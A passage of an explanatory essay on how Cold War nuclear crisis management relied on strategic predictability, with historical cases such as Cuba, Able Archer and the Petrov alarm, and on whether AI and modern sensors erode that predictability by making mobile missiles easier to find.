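# AI and the Predictability That Nuclear Crisis Management Relies On

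## What did managing a nuclear crisis rely on during the Cold War?

Nuclear crisis management is the effort of nuclear-armed governments to get through a confrontation without a nuclear war, usually while still pursuing their aims in it. The United States and the Soviet Union did this repeatedly between the late 1940s and 1991, over Berlin, Cuba, the Middle East and elsewhere. Although neither trusted the other, they had some strategic predictability, meaning that each could foresee, within limits, what the other's forces could do and how its leaders were likely to act in a crisis.

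Robbin Laird, an American defence commentator, attributes the predictability that crisis management relied on to several conditions in *From Crisis Management to Chaos Management* (2026). Three of them concern what one side could know about the other. A stable baseline is a known pattern of normal activity that lets an observer recognise a dangerous departure. Bounded uncertainty means knowing the range within which a rival's forces and plans lie, but not exactly what they are. An observable indicator is an outward sign, such as dispersing missiles, of what a rival is preparing or able to do. Laird thinks artificial intelligence (AI) is eroding all three. How much that would matter depends on what the conditions did in practice and on the kind of nuclear forces the two sides had.

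### Forces that could survive an attack

Deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to retaliate. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that owning nuclear weapons was not enough to deter an attack, contrary to the common view. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," he wrote. Strategists now call this a second-strike capability, meaning the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack.

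Deterrence depends on how many weapons could still reach and destroy their targets after an enemy attack. The journalist Richard Rovere had argued that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that the attacker would target the bombers, and that each would have about one chance in a million of surviving, even at ten separate sites in shelters strong enough to stand anywhere outside the bomb crater. Survival was one of six requirements he listed. A retaliatory force also had to operate affordably and safely in peacetime, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy its targets despite civil defence. The force had to meet each requirement in turn, so failing any one of them would undermine the threat of retaliation.

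Wohlstetter had in mind counterforce attacks, which target an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. Being vulnerable to such an attack can invite one. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a teaching resource, gives an example from before the nuclear age. In 1941 the United States lined up B-17 bombers in the Philippines, hoping to deter Japan, but the parked aircraft made an attractive target.

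In a crisis, vulnerable forces put leaders on both sides under time pressure. A government that expects to lose its missiles if it waits has a reason to fire early, and an opponent who knows this has a reason to fire even earlier. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, concluded that the two enemies had a common interest in reducing the advantage of going first, because that advantage made war more likely even if both sides had it equally. Forces that an attacker cannot find or destroy remove much of this pressure. During the Cold War, these included submarines carrying long-range nuclear missiles, missiles in hardened underground silos, and later mobile launchers, which are vehicles that carry and fire missiles. A leader who knows that the submarines would survive an attack can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. Schelling,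 in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, made the same case for surviving forces as a protection against wars started by accident, false alarm or a third party's mischief.

A state without that assurance may adopt launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) attributes the American launch-on-warning posture to the vulnerability of land-based missiles at fixed sites.

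Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when war looks likely. Hermann's *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations* defines it in terms of both sides' confidence that strong reasons against attacking still hold. A crisis can weaken that confidence even when the forces have not changed. Leaders may learn that key units are out of service for maintenance. They may take a sensible precaution, such as sending bombers into the air, which the other side reads as preparation for attack. They also get tired, and their opponents try to deceive them. So each side needed a secure force and also had to be able to read the other.

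### Stable baselines

The National Intelligence Estimate *Probable Intelligence Warning of Soviet Attack on the US* (April 1961) describes how the American intelligence agencies hoped to detect a coming Soviet attack. They had no access to the Soviet leadership's deliberations and thought they might never get it, so they had to rely on Soviet behaviour. The agencies wrote that over the years they had acquired "a fair understanding of the norms of Soviet behavior", and a standing committee with its own National Indications Center looked for abnormalities that might signify preparations for war.

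Soviet submarine patrols show how such a norm worked and how it changed. By 1961, Soviet submarines had occasionally reconnoitred the American coast, but they did not regularly patrol within missile range. The agencies reasoned that Soviet planners would therefore have to weigh the extra firepower of a submarine deployment against the risk of giving the attack away. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Soviet "Yankee"-class submarines began patrolling the Atlantic in 1969 and the Pacific in 1971, and through the mid-1970s about three were on patrol in the Atlantic and one in the Pacific at any time, roughly 15% of the force. A deployment that would have caused alarm in 1961 was now routine, but a sudden departure of most of the remaining 85% would have been alarming. Further changes were slow enough to follow. As Soviet missiles gained range, the submarines pulled back towards home waters,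 a shift that Nukestrat, a website on nuclear forces, maps over two decades.

American forces had a graded scale of their own. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, the Pentagon devised the Defense Condition (DEFCON) system in 1959 to coordinate increases in alert levels. In May 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, walked out of the Paris summit, the secretary of defense moved the level from 4 to 3, one step closer to war. Smithsonian Magazine counts only four known worldwide increases, including that one, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, so an increase was rare enough to be hard to mistake for routine.

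Normal periods were not necessarily calm, however. Local and regional alerts were far more common, and in *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021), a collection of declassified records, researchers at the National Security Archive describe an "almost reflexive reliance on displays of military force" during the 1950s and early 1960s. An observer needed to know how much alarm was usual.

### Bounded uncertainty

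Early in the Cold War, estimates of Soviet forces had very wide bounds. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of the agency's work on those forces, describes a country full of soldiers where outsiders could see almost nothing of the bases, deployed weapons or arms industry. Soviet authorities showed some weapons at the annual May Day parade, but made sure the display misled as much as it informed.

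The bounds then narrowed quickly. In September 1961 the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reported a "sharp downward revision" in the agencies' figure for Soviet intercontinental missiles, to between 10 and 25 launchers. The revision was based on new information, much of it from the first photographic satellites. Two years later, in an estimate that the US State Department has since published, analysts put the operational force on 1 October 1963 at 105 to 120 launchers. By then they had identified 18 launch complexes, all begun before December 1961, with about 220 launchers at various stages of construction.

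Analysts could also use those figures to estimate the size of future forces. A missile complex took years to build and the work was visible from above, so an analyst who had found most of the building sites could roughly estimate the most missiles a country could have the next year. The actual number could still be higher, but probably by dozens of missiles rather than thousands.

American agencies also used estimates of range to decide where to look for an attack. The Soviet Bison jet bomber could barely reach the United States and return, so the agencies watched the Arctic bases where they expected a heavy raid to refuel. Soviet missile submarines in 1961 had weapons with an estimated range of about 350 nautical miles (650 kilometres). Seabed listening equipment had a fair chance of detecting an approaching force as far out as 400 nautical miles, which might give a few hours' or a day's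 notice before the submarines reached their firing positions. That margin disappeared when the range of the missiles grew.

### Observable indicators

Large military operations leave traces. The agencies estimated in 1961 that the Soviet Union would need a week or ten days to bring its roughly 1,500 long-range bombers and supporting aircraft to peak readiness. They expected unusual flights, more intensive maintenance and urgent supply deliveries during that time. They also listed less obvious signs, such as a worldwide effort to collect weather data and tight new controls on civil air traffic along the northern routes. They thought they had a better than even chance of noticing an attack by about 500 aircraft in time, but virtually no chance with ballistic missiles.

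*U.S. Submarines Keep Vigilant Watch on Soviet Strategic Missile Submarines* describes how the Americans combined several sources of intelligence at sea. Reconnaissance satellites spotted submarines preparing to leave port, and radio listening stations picked up signals that suggested a departure. Alerted by these sources, operators of SOSUS, a network of microphones on the seabed, detected the submarines as they passed Norway or the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. American attack submarines then tried to follow them.

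By the 1980s, after watching Soviet forces prepare to intervene in Afghanistan and Poland, the agencies were more confident that they could detect preparations for a land war. In the Director of Central Intelligence's *Warning of War in Europe* (1984), they judged that they would soon detect many indicators if the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, began to prepare for war with NATO. They were less sure that they could always distinguish such preparations from an exercise, and they expected analysts to agree on hostile intent late, if at all. Indicators were evidence of what an opponent could do, but analysts still had to judge its intent.

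### Satellites, the hotline and treaties

Part of this knowledge came from espionage in the broad sense, and part from arrangements that the two governments made with each other.

Reconnaissance satellites began as a way to spy, but the United States and the Soviet Union later agreed, in effect, to tolerate them. The United States recovered its first satellite film of Soviet territory in August 1960. In the 1972 arms agreements known as SALT I, both governments promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", the diplomatic phrase for satellites and similar sensors, and not to deliberately hide weapons in ways that would impede verification.

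Schelling recognized in 1960 that a satellite photograph that warns a defender can also give an attacker a target. He expected that "the friendly warning satellite" of one year might look like an aid to surprise attack the next, and he suggested that rivals who wanted to keep missiles safe on railways might agree to forgo certain kinds of surveillance. A crisis is calmer when each side knows roughly how many missiles the other has, but knowing exactly where all of them are at a given moment may make it worse.

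The hotline addressed a simpler problem, the slowness of messages between Washington and Moscow, which took hours to arrive during the Cuban Missile Crisis. In June 1963 the two governments agreed on a direct link, and it opened that August. It was a teletype line, so each side wrote in its own language and had time to think. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to explain a departure from the baseline before Moscow could misread it. American carrier aircraft had suddenly taken off, and he told Moscow that they were going to help the USS *Liberty*, a ship that Israeli forces had attacked.

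Naval commanders also needed rules for more frequent encounters, because Soviet and American warships had been shadowing, crowding and occasionally colliding with each other for years. In the Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972, the two navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, to signal their manoeuvres, and not to simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships. Their officers met every year to review complaints. With fewer mock attacks, a gun trained on a ship was more likely to be a real threat.

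Arms treaties reduced uncertainty about the size of each side's nuclear forces. A satellite can photograph a silo but can't show how many warheads the missile inside carries, so negotiators agreed on counting rules. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, counted every launcher built for a missile type as a multiple-warhead launcher once a country had tested that type with several independently aimed warheads. The rule might overstate a country's forces, but it didn't require trusting that country's claims about how many warheads its missiles carried.

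In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of ground-launched missiles, exchange data on them and admit each other's inspectors. Hermann thought the treaty improved crisis stability, particularly from the Soviet side, because it eliminated the American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could have destroyed much of the Soviet command system with little or no warning. He was less enthusiastic about the nuclear risk reduction centres that the two governments had agreed in September to open in Washington and Moscow, calling them a pale version of the joint crisis centre that three American senators had first proposed.

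The START treaty, which the two presidents signed in July 1991, was more detailed, with regular data exchanges, notifications and several kinds of inspection. It also covered mobile launchers. Each side could ask the other to display them in the open at their bases, where satellites could count them, and afterwards the launchers could move and hide again. This came close to what Schelling had wanted, since it showed how many launchers there were without revealing their wartime positions.

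### Machine learning and sensor fusion

Cold War analysts worked mostly by hand, comparing photographs, logging radio traffic and arguing about what was normal. Two techniques now automate parts of this work.

Machine learning software derives its rules from examples instead of relying on people to write them. Under the older method, a programmer who wanted software to find missile launchers in satellite photographs would specify what to look for, such as a vehicle of a certain length with a certain number of axles. With machine learning, engineers collect thousands of photographs in which people have marked the launchers. The software labels the launchers itself, compares its labels with the marks, and adjusts a large set of internal numbers until the two agree. It then applies those numbers to new photographs. Lin (2025), writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, stresses that this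 is still a way of programming computers, even though it frees people from writing much of the code.

Engineers can use the same method to produce a baseline. They feed the software months of data on ordinary activity at a base, and it flags whatever does not fit. The weak point is the supply of examples. If conditions change so that new data no longer resemble the training data, which specialists call distribution shift, the learned rules may fail without any outward sign. Trinkunas and Lin note that real nuclear crises are so few that developers may have to make up training data from simulations and wargames. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The April 1961 estimate raised a related concern about the warning procedures of its time, stating that warning could never be automatic because nobody could predict which abnormalities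 would appear before an attack.

Sensor fusion combines data from several kinds of sensor into one estimate of what is where. The hunt for Soviet submarines was an early version, in which people combined data from satellites, radio stations and seabed microphones, using each to direct the next. Combining sensors can reduce errors. Suppose a radar and a camera each mistake one ordinary lorry in a hundred for a missile launcher. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about only one lorry in ten thousand. If an opponent builds a decoy that fools both, the mistakes are no longer independent and much of the gain is lost.

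### Laird's thesis and the replies to it

In his February 2026 essay, Laird adds two conditions of Cold War crisis management to baselines, bounds and indicators. The first is measured timescales. Even fast developments, such as a mobilisation or a blockade, took days or weeks, which left time to deliberate and send messages through back channels. The second is human-centred dynamics, meaning that the things to be predicted were human decisions, made at human speed. He argues that AI erodes all five conditions, and that governments are moving from crisis management to what he calls "chaos management", in which the basic parameters keep changing.

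He gives three mechanisms, based on a paper about AI and international security that OpenAI published the same month. AI may compress decades of research into a few years, so a navy cannot know whether its submarines will stay hidden for five years or fifty. Breakthroughs may happen inside data centres, where satellites cannot photograph them as they can a missile test. Capabilities may also improve in jumps, so a balance that looks stable can suddenly become unstable. A later essay, *The Challenge of Chaos Management* (Laird, 2026), goes further and calls traditional crisis management "actively dangerous" because its designers assumed slow-moving systems with slack.

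Laird supports this thesis mostly with scenarios. His submarine example is hypothetical, and his field research concerns Marine Corps aviation, the Coast Guard and European defence. He offers no case of a nuclear crisis that AI made harder to manage. Narrower versions of the worry have wider support. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warn that military AI outside nuclear weapon systems could shorten the time for decisions and threaten second-strike forces. Trinkunas and Lin think widespread sensors, AI processing and precise conventional weapons may together put mobile missiles and submarines at some additional risk.

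Critics can dispute different parts of the argument. Historians can answer that the conditions never fully held, and the agencies' admission in 1961 that they could expect virtually no advance warning of a missile attack gives this some support. Another reply is that physics and deception still protect nuclear forces. Seawater blocks light and most radio waves within a short distance, whatever software processes the sensor data, and Trinkunas and Lin, despite their worries, note that a defender can feed false data to even a very dense sensor network. Others expect AI to improve warning. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), from the American research organisation CNA, identifies ways AI could reduce nuclear risk as well as ways it could increase it, and SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) lists better strategic warning among the effects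 of AI, alongside better targeting.

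## Were Cold War rivals as predictable as the argument assumes?

Laird argues that AI is eroding the predictability of nuclear rivals. The size of that loss depends on how predictable they were before. Much of the evidence came out only decades later, when Soviet veterans began to talk and archives in Eastern Europe opened. American agencies were good at counting large weapons that could be photographed, at least once they had satellites. They were much worse at estimating warheads and troop numbers and at judging Soviet intentions, and Soviet officials also misread American intentions.

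### The missile gap

During the 1960 presidential election, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* describes this "missile gap" as a myth, which better intelligence corrected in 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev had encouraged the myth by boasting that his country was turning out missiles "like sausages", although he knew it was behind, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By October 1962 the Soviet Union had about 42 missiles that could reach the United States, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis: A Nuclear Order of Battle* (Norris, 2012). At the height of its alert that November, the United States had 182 intercontinental missiles ready to fire.

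The worst errors were in forecasts. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, cite the political scientist Daryl Press for the view that American officials argued fiercely about what the Soviet Union would build but agreed, with "amazing accuracy", on what it already had. That is somewhat generous, because in September 1961 the agencies sharply cut their estimate of existing Soviet launchers. Until satellites had photographed the whole country, estimates were too imprecise to settle even which side was ahead.

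The United States continued to overestimate threats even after it had better photographs. By the late 1970s, its satellites had been photographing Soviet missile sites for well over a decade. Yet a Soviet missile programme made many Americans feel vulnerable again, and the United States responded with a massive build-up of its own. Podvig (2008) argues in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* that the vulnerability was not real.

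### Cuba in October 1962

American intelligence on the Soviet missiles in Cuba was good. A U-2 spy plane photographed the missile bases on 14 October, before any of the regiments was fully ready. Heitchue (2022) explains in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* that analysts recognised the bases from satellite photographs of the same layout in the Soviet Union and from the missile's manual, which had been supplied by Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and British intelligence. Specialists could then use details such as the position of a fuelling truck to judge how soon a missile could fire.

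Other parts of the deployment surprised American officials, in one case thirty years later. The figures below come from Heitchue, Norris, and Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2013).

| | What American officials believed | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet troops in Cuba | About 20,000 to 22,000 | 41,902, including at least 10,000 trained combat troops |
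| Warheads for tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons | Probably none | 98: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for Luna rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft |
| Warheads for the medium-range missiles | Never detected; accounts differ on whether officials assumed they had arrived | 36 |
| Nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines | Not suspected | 4, one on each of four submarines |

The CIA had information that could have prevented the error about troops. According to Samuel Halpern, an officer in the agency's operations branch, his group had concluded in September 1962 that 45,000 to 50,000 Soviet military personnel were in Cuba. The agency's analysts did not adopt the figure, and nobody has satisfactorily explained why. James Blight and David Welch, whom Heitchue cites, suspect that the analysts concluded the Soviets were there to train Cubans because that was what they expected to find.

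Expectations also led the Americans to misinterpret photographs of the tactical weapons. On 25 October analysts spotted Luna launchers, which could fire either nuclear or conventional warheads, but planners discounted the possibility that nuclear warheads were on the island. Analysts also mistook the nuclear-capable cruise missiles for a conventional coastal-defence type.

Soviet commanders in Cuba had the physical means to use the tactical weapons without asking Moscow, but historians still dispute whether they had the authority. In September the Defence Ministry drafted an order allowing them to fire if the United States attacked and they lost contact with Moscow, but the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment and revealed the warheads at a conference in Havana in 1992, said that Malinovsky had given the permission orally.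 On 27 October Moscow sent a cable forbidding any use without its orders, which suggests some worry about what the commanders thought they could do. The National Security Archive infers that the commanders would in all likelihood have fired on an American landing force. Khrushchev gave way on 28 October. According to Norris, the United States had plans to invade if he did not do so by that day.

American ships dropped practice depth charges to signal Soviet submarines to surface. One submarine, B-59, surfaced on the night of 27 October to charge its batteries. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, recalled searchlights, aircraft 20 to 30 metres overhead and bursts of cannon fire (National Security Archive, 2022). Ryurik Ketov, who captained another submarine in the group, later said that B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear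 torpedo. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed Savitsky, and the order never reached the torpedo officer. The evidence for the order is second-hand, because neither Ketov nor the other officers who confirmed it witnessed the exchange. Arkhipov did witness it, but he avoided the subject in public.

Signs of Soviet readiness were mixed. American military attachés in Moscow watched the city around the clock for evacuations, civil defence measures or unusual truck traffic, and saw nothing out of the ordinary. After Kennedy's speech on 22 October, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, detected the highest state of alert it had ever observed among Soviet air defences. Soviet offensive forces stayed below their highest stage of alert, which the agency's historian took as a sign that Moscow did not mean to fire first.

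The peaceful outcome is poor evidence that the two sides understood each other's forces. Heitchue suggests that ignorance may have helped, because Kennedy would have found it politically harder to promise not to invade if he had known what weapons the Soviet troops had. Kennedy's caution mattered more than his estimates. He chose a naval blockade when, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, almost all of his advisers recommended air strikes.

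### What each side thought the other intended

In 1995 the BDM Corporation, a Pentagon contractor, compared American assessments of Soviet strategy with its interviews with former Soviet officers and weapons officials. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises the results. BDM concluded that Americans had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how strongly the fear of nuclear war restrained Soviet leaders. American officials had also come to play down the chance of a pre-emptive strike, in which Moscow would fire first after seeing the United States prepare to attack, although Soviet leaders had kept that option open for years. An American precaution during a severe crisis could therefore have provoked an attack that Washington thought improbable.

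Virtually all the Soviet interviewees said they had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike, partly because of satellite photographs. These showed American missile silos grouped close together with relatively little overhead protection, and Soviet commanders inferred from this vulnerability that the missiles were meant for a first strike. The photographs were accurate, but the commanders inferred much more than the images showed. Their inference had some basis, though, because American war plans did include an option to strike first on warning of a Soviet attack.

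These interviews relied on memory, and Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely satisfied with its findings. But the interviews suggest that each government could know a good deal about the other's weapons and still be badly wrong about why it had them.

### RYAN and Able Archer

In the early 1980s the KGB (the Soviet security service) and its allies tried to detect an attack by collecting indicators and analysing them by computer. The programme was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) reconstructs it largely from East German, Czech and Soviet records.

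Agents were to look for military signs, such as more intensive missile maintenance or the distribution of protective suits to troops. They were also to watch for unusually full car parks at government offices, officials abruptly leaving dinners, large blood drives, museums evacuating their collections, transfers of assets to Swiss banks and the mass slaughter of livestock. Most of these signs have innocent explanations, so the designers needed to know which combinations were meaningful, and they were still arguing about that in 1983.

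According to Blank's *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War*, RYAN also had a model of relative power that combined 40,000 military, political and economic factors. More than 200 KGB employees entered the data. The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Soviet leaders considered 70% or more to be safe, and by 1983 the figure had fallen to 45%. Even if this calculation of Soviet weakness was sound, it could not show whether an American president wanted to attack.

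From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Relations were already very bad. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Western Europe. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, later said that Moscow had feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. According to Blank, RYAN had helped convince Soviet leaders that a first strike was probable, and they put an air army on alert with preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons. General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, saw the heightened alert and decided not to raise the American alert level in response.

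Miles rejects most of this account. He argues that RYAN was a research project in 1983, not a working alarm. About a month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told his East German colleagues that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Officials did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986, so Blank cannot be right that all of them fed the model in 1983. Many of RYAN's intended users also distrusted it, which is the opposite of automation bias. One senior Soviet official pointed out that American computers had mistaken flocks of geese for nuclear attacks, and the East German spy chief Markus Wolf thought the effort was a waste of time.

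The historians also disagree about what Soviet leaders believed. Those who think war was close, such as Nate Jones of the National Security Archive, rely mainly on Gordievsky and on Western documents. Miles argues that some Americans' belief that Moscow was afraid does not show that it was. He finds nothing in the Warsaw Pact records to suggest that leaders thought NATO might use the exercise as cover for a surprise attack, or that they considered a pre-emptive strike of their own. Soviet memoirs that discuss the airliner at length do not mention Able Archer.

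His case is stronger on present evidence, although the KGB's archives remain largely closed. American officials disagreed too. In May 1984 the intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders had not perceived a genuine danger of imminent conflict. In February 1990 a presidential advisory board concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". Even with more than six years to interview officials and re-examine the records, they could not say with confidence how the Soviet leadership had interpreted the exercise.

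### The Petrov false alarm

In September 1983, a few weeks before Able Archer, the Soviet early-warning system Oko indicated that five American intercontinental missiles were on their way. Its sensors had in fact picked up sunlight reflecting off unusual clouds. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had perhaps 20 minutes before the missiles would have landed. He reported a malfunction. According to Brookings, he reasoned that a real American attack would almost certainly be much larger, because five missiles would do little damage to Soviet nuclear forces and would bring retaliation.

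Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. That is hard to know, since his superiors would still have had to decide what to do with his report. The incident is better evidence about how people interpret warnings. Petrov had a settled idea of how the United States would begin a nuclear war, and the alarm did not fit it. In this sense, strategic predictability worked even at one of the worst moments in relations between the two countries.

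This safeguard was fragile, however. As Brookings points out, another officer might have taken the same reading of five missiles for an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership, for which a small strike would have made sense.

### Hidden forces that were easier to find than analysts assumed

Many Cold War analysts thought submarines and mobile missiles had made a disarming first strike practically impossible. Long and Green argue that these analysts were wrong about the United States, whose intelligence on such targets was far better than outside experts believed.

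Their best evidence concerns submarines. Sound travels more slowly as seawater gets colder with depth, then speeds up again as the pressure rises. Sound waves bend towards the layer where they travel slowest, and noise that enters this "deep sound channel" can carry for hundreds of miles. The SOSUS microphones used this channel to detect Soviet submarines, and the rough positions they gave were enough for American submarines to start a search. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, American submarines sometimes followed a Soviet missile submarine for its whole patrol, and they stayed so close that they collided with Soviet submarines at least three times in 1970.

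Tracking Soviet submarines became harder when longer-range missiles let the new Delta-class submarines of the 1970s stay near home, in defended waters too shallow for the deep sound channel. The United States responded with temporary listening fields, ships towing long lines of microphones and, reportedly, taps on Soviet naval cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the navy could identify individual Soviet submarines and "know exactly where they were".

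The record on mobile missiles is thinner. In July 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed the road-mobile SS-25, President Ronald Reagan ordered an urgent programme to attack such targets. According to an official history, the standard was the ability to destroy at least 50 to 75% of the force. Long and Green describe how American intelligence might have found the missiles. An SS-25 weighed more than 100 tons, which limited the roads it could use, and it travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards who probably talked to one another by radio. Satellites could locate a transmitter only to within an area several kilometres across. But if listeners had learned over months that a certain code name meant a certain clearing in the forest, one intercepted message might give the exact position.

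How often this succeeded remains secret. Censors have blacked out both pages on the effort against mobile missiles in the history of the National Security Agency. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises the research but expects critics to object to how often Long and Green rely on words such as "likely" and "could have". The objection is fair for mobile missiles. An advanced drone meant to follow them continuously never entered service. The evidence for submarines is firmer and includes recorded trails, collisions and the testimony of commanders.

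Long and Green do not claim that an American first strike would have worked. A strike would also have had to destroy hardened silos and arrive before the Soviet Union could launch, and they take no position on whether it could have. But if they are right about the submarines, good American intelligence made the Soviet Union less secure. Moscow seems to have known at least part of this from a spy ring inside the US Navy. Green made a broader version of the argument in a later book, *The Revolution that Failed*. According to a review in War on the Rocks, he traces the period's arms competition to policymakers' doubts that their nuclear arsenals would survive an attack.

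### Whether predictability improved over time

A defender of Laird's premise can reply that the worst surprises came early, before the rivals had much practice or many agreements. This reply has some merit, since the hotline, the Incidents at Sea agreement and the first limits on missiles all came after the Cuban missile crisis. Routine also helped. NATO held exercises like Able Archer every year, and Miles reports that Warsaw Pact intelligence officers had correctly identified the purpose of the 1980 version. If he is right about 1983, they knew what a normal NATO nuclear exercise looked like even in a year of very high tension.

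But progress was uneven. According to IDA, an American defence research institute, both sides had moved their nuclear training from large public manoeuvres to less visible exercises by 1982. Arms control was also a form of competition. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes how the Reagan administration sought an advantage through the language of strategic stability, stressing the dangers of heavy Soviet missiles while playing down its own growing ability to destroy Soviet forces. The treaties that opened missile bases to inspectors came only in 1987 and 1991, when the confrontation was ending.

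Mistakes may also have become more dangerous as knowledge improved. Norris thinks it probably helped that forces were still immature in 1962. Later, when each side's alerts were more closely tied to the other's, a sensible precaution by one side could have set off a chain of responses.

The three conditions therefore held to different degrees. From about 1961, uncertainty was bounded for missile launchers at fixed sites, but not for warheads or troops overseas, and forecasts remained poor. Stable baselines were most useful for activities the other side repeated often, such as submarine patrols and annual exercises. They were of little help in 1962, when Khrushchev acted in a way American analysts did not expect. Observable indicators could show that forces were on alert, but in 1983 the reason was still open to argument. Secure retaliation was supposed to make such errors survivable, but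 it was in some doubt for Soviet submarines by about 1970, long before anyone used machine learning to search for them.

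## Can AI find and track mobile missile launchers?

Russia, China and North Korea all keep some of their nuclear missiles on mobile launchers. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Bracken, 2020) reports that nearly every nuclear-armed country except the United States has come to prefer mobile missiles since the 1990s, because precise weapons can now destroy fixed sites. A mobile launcher is easy to destroy once an attacker knows where it is, so its safety depends almost entirely on staying hidden.

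To destroy a hidden launcher, an attacker has to detect it, recognise it, track it, pass its position to a weapon and get the weapon there before the launcher moves. American planners faced the same steps in the 1980s when they planned to hunt Soviet SS-25s. Machine learning can greatly speed up some of these steps but does very little for others, and the attack fails if any step fails.

### The case that hiding is getting harder

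Long and Green argued in 2015 that hidden nuclear forces were easier to find than most analysts assumed. Two years later, the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made a broader case based on newer technology. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their summary for the Belfer Center, lists three ways to protect nuclear forces, which are hardening them, concealing them and having many of them. They argue that greater accuracy has undermined hardening. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo, and they put the chance in 2017 at about 90%.

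Lieber and Press's case on concealment relies more on trends. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. By 2017 the United States had better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and could process the data much faster. They still called finding mobile forces "a major challenge", but they thought no country could take concealment for granted any longer.

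Lieber and Press also modelled how much of North Korea's road network modern sensors could watch. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, thought the analysis impressive but noted a footnote in which they concede that the results do not apply directly to much bigger countries such as Russia and China. Their model is therefore evidence about small nuclear powers, and the argument about large ones is an extrapolation.

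Bracken describes Cold War reconnaissance as "low touch", because satellites passed occasionally and agents rarely reported. In "high touch" reconnaissance, satellites, drones, security cameras, phone tracking and hacked computers would each detect the same launcher repeatedly. AI would aim the sensors, extract the target from their data and link it to weapons. Bracken does not expect a breakthrough from any single sensor. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published in June 2026, accepts that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today, partly because an attacker does not know where all the launchers are. It suggests that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s.

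### What satellites and drones can see

The strongest evidence for growing transparency is the falling price of satellites. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) compares the French SPOT satellites of 1986 to 1993 with the SkySats of the American company Planet. A SPOT satellite weighed 1,800 kilograms, cost $200 million and could distinguish details about 10 metres across. A SkySat weighs 110 kilograms, costs less than $5 million and can distinguish details half a metre across. Planet's 21 SkySats can photograph a given place six times a day on average, and the company plans to increase this to up to 30 times a day.

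But these are optical satellites, which need daylight and fairly clear skies. Over land, these conditions hold about 30% of the time on average. Fetter and Sankaran checked hourly weather data for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that all four were visible at once for only 64 hours in 2021, less than 1% of the year. They conclude that even continuous optical coverage should not seriously threaten nuclear forces.

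Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar uses the satellite's own motion to imitate a much larger antenna, which gives a sharp image of the ground. Another technique, moving target indication, detects vehicles because their motion slightly changes the frequency of the echo. This is hard from orbit because the satellite's own speed changes the frequency far more than a lorry's does, but Canada's RADARSAT-2 has detected cars moving at only 8 km/h. Moving target indication cannot detect a launcher that has stopped, so the operator has to look for it in the images instead.

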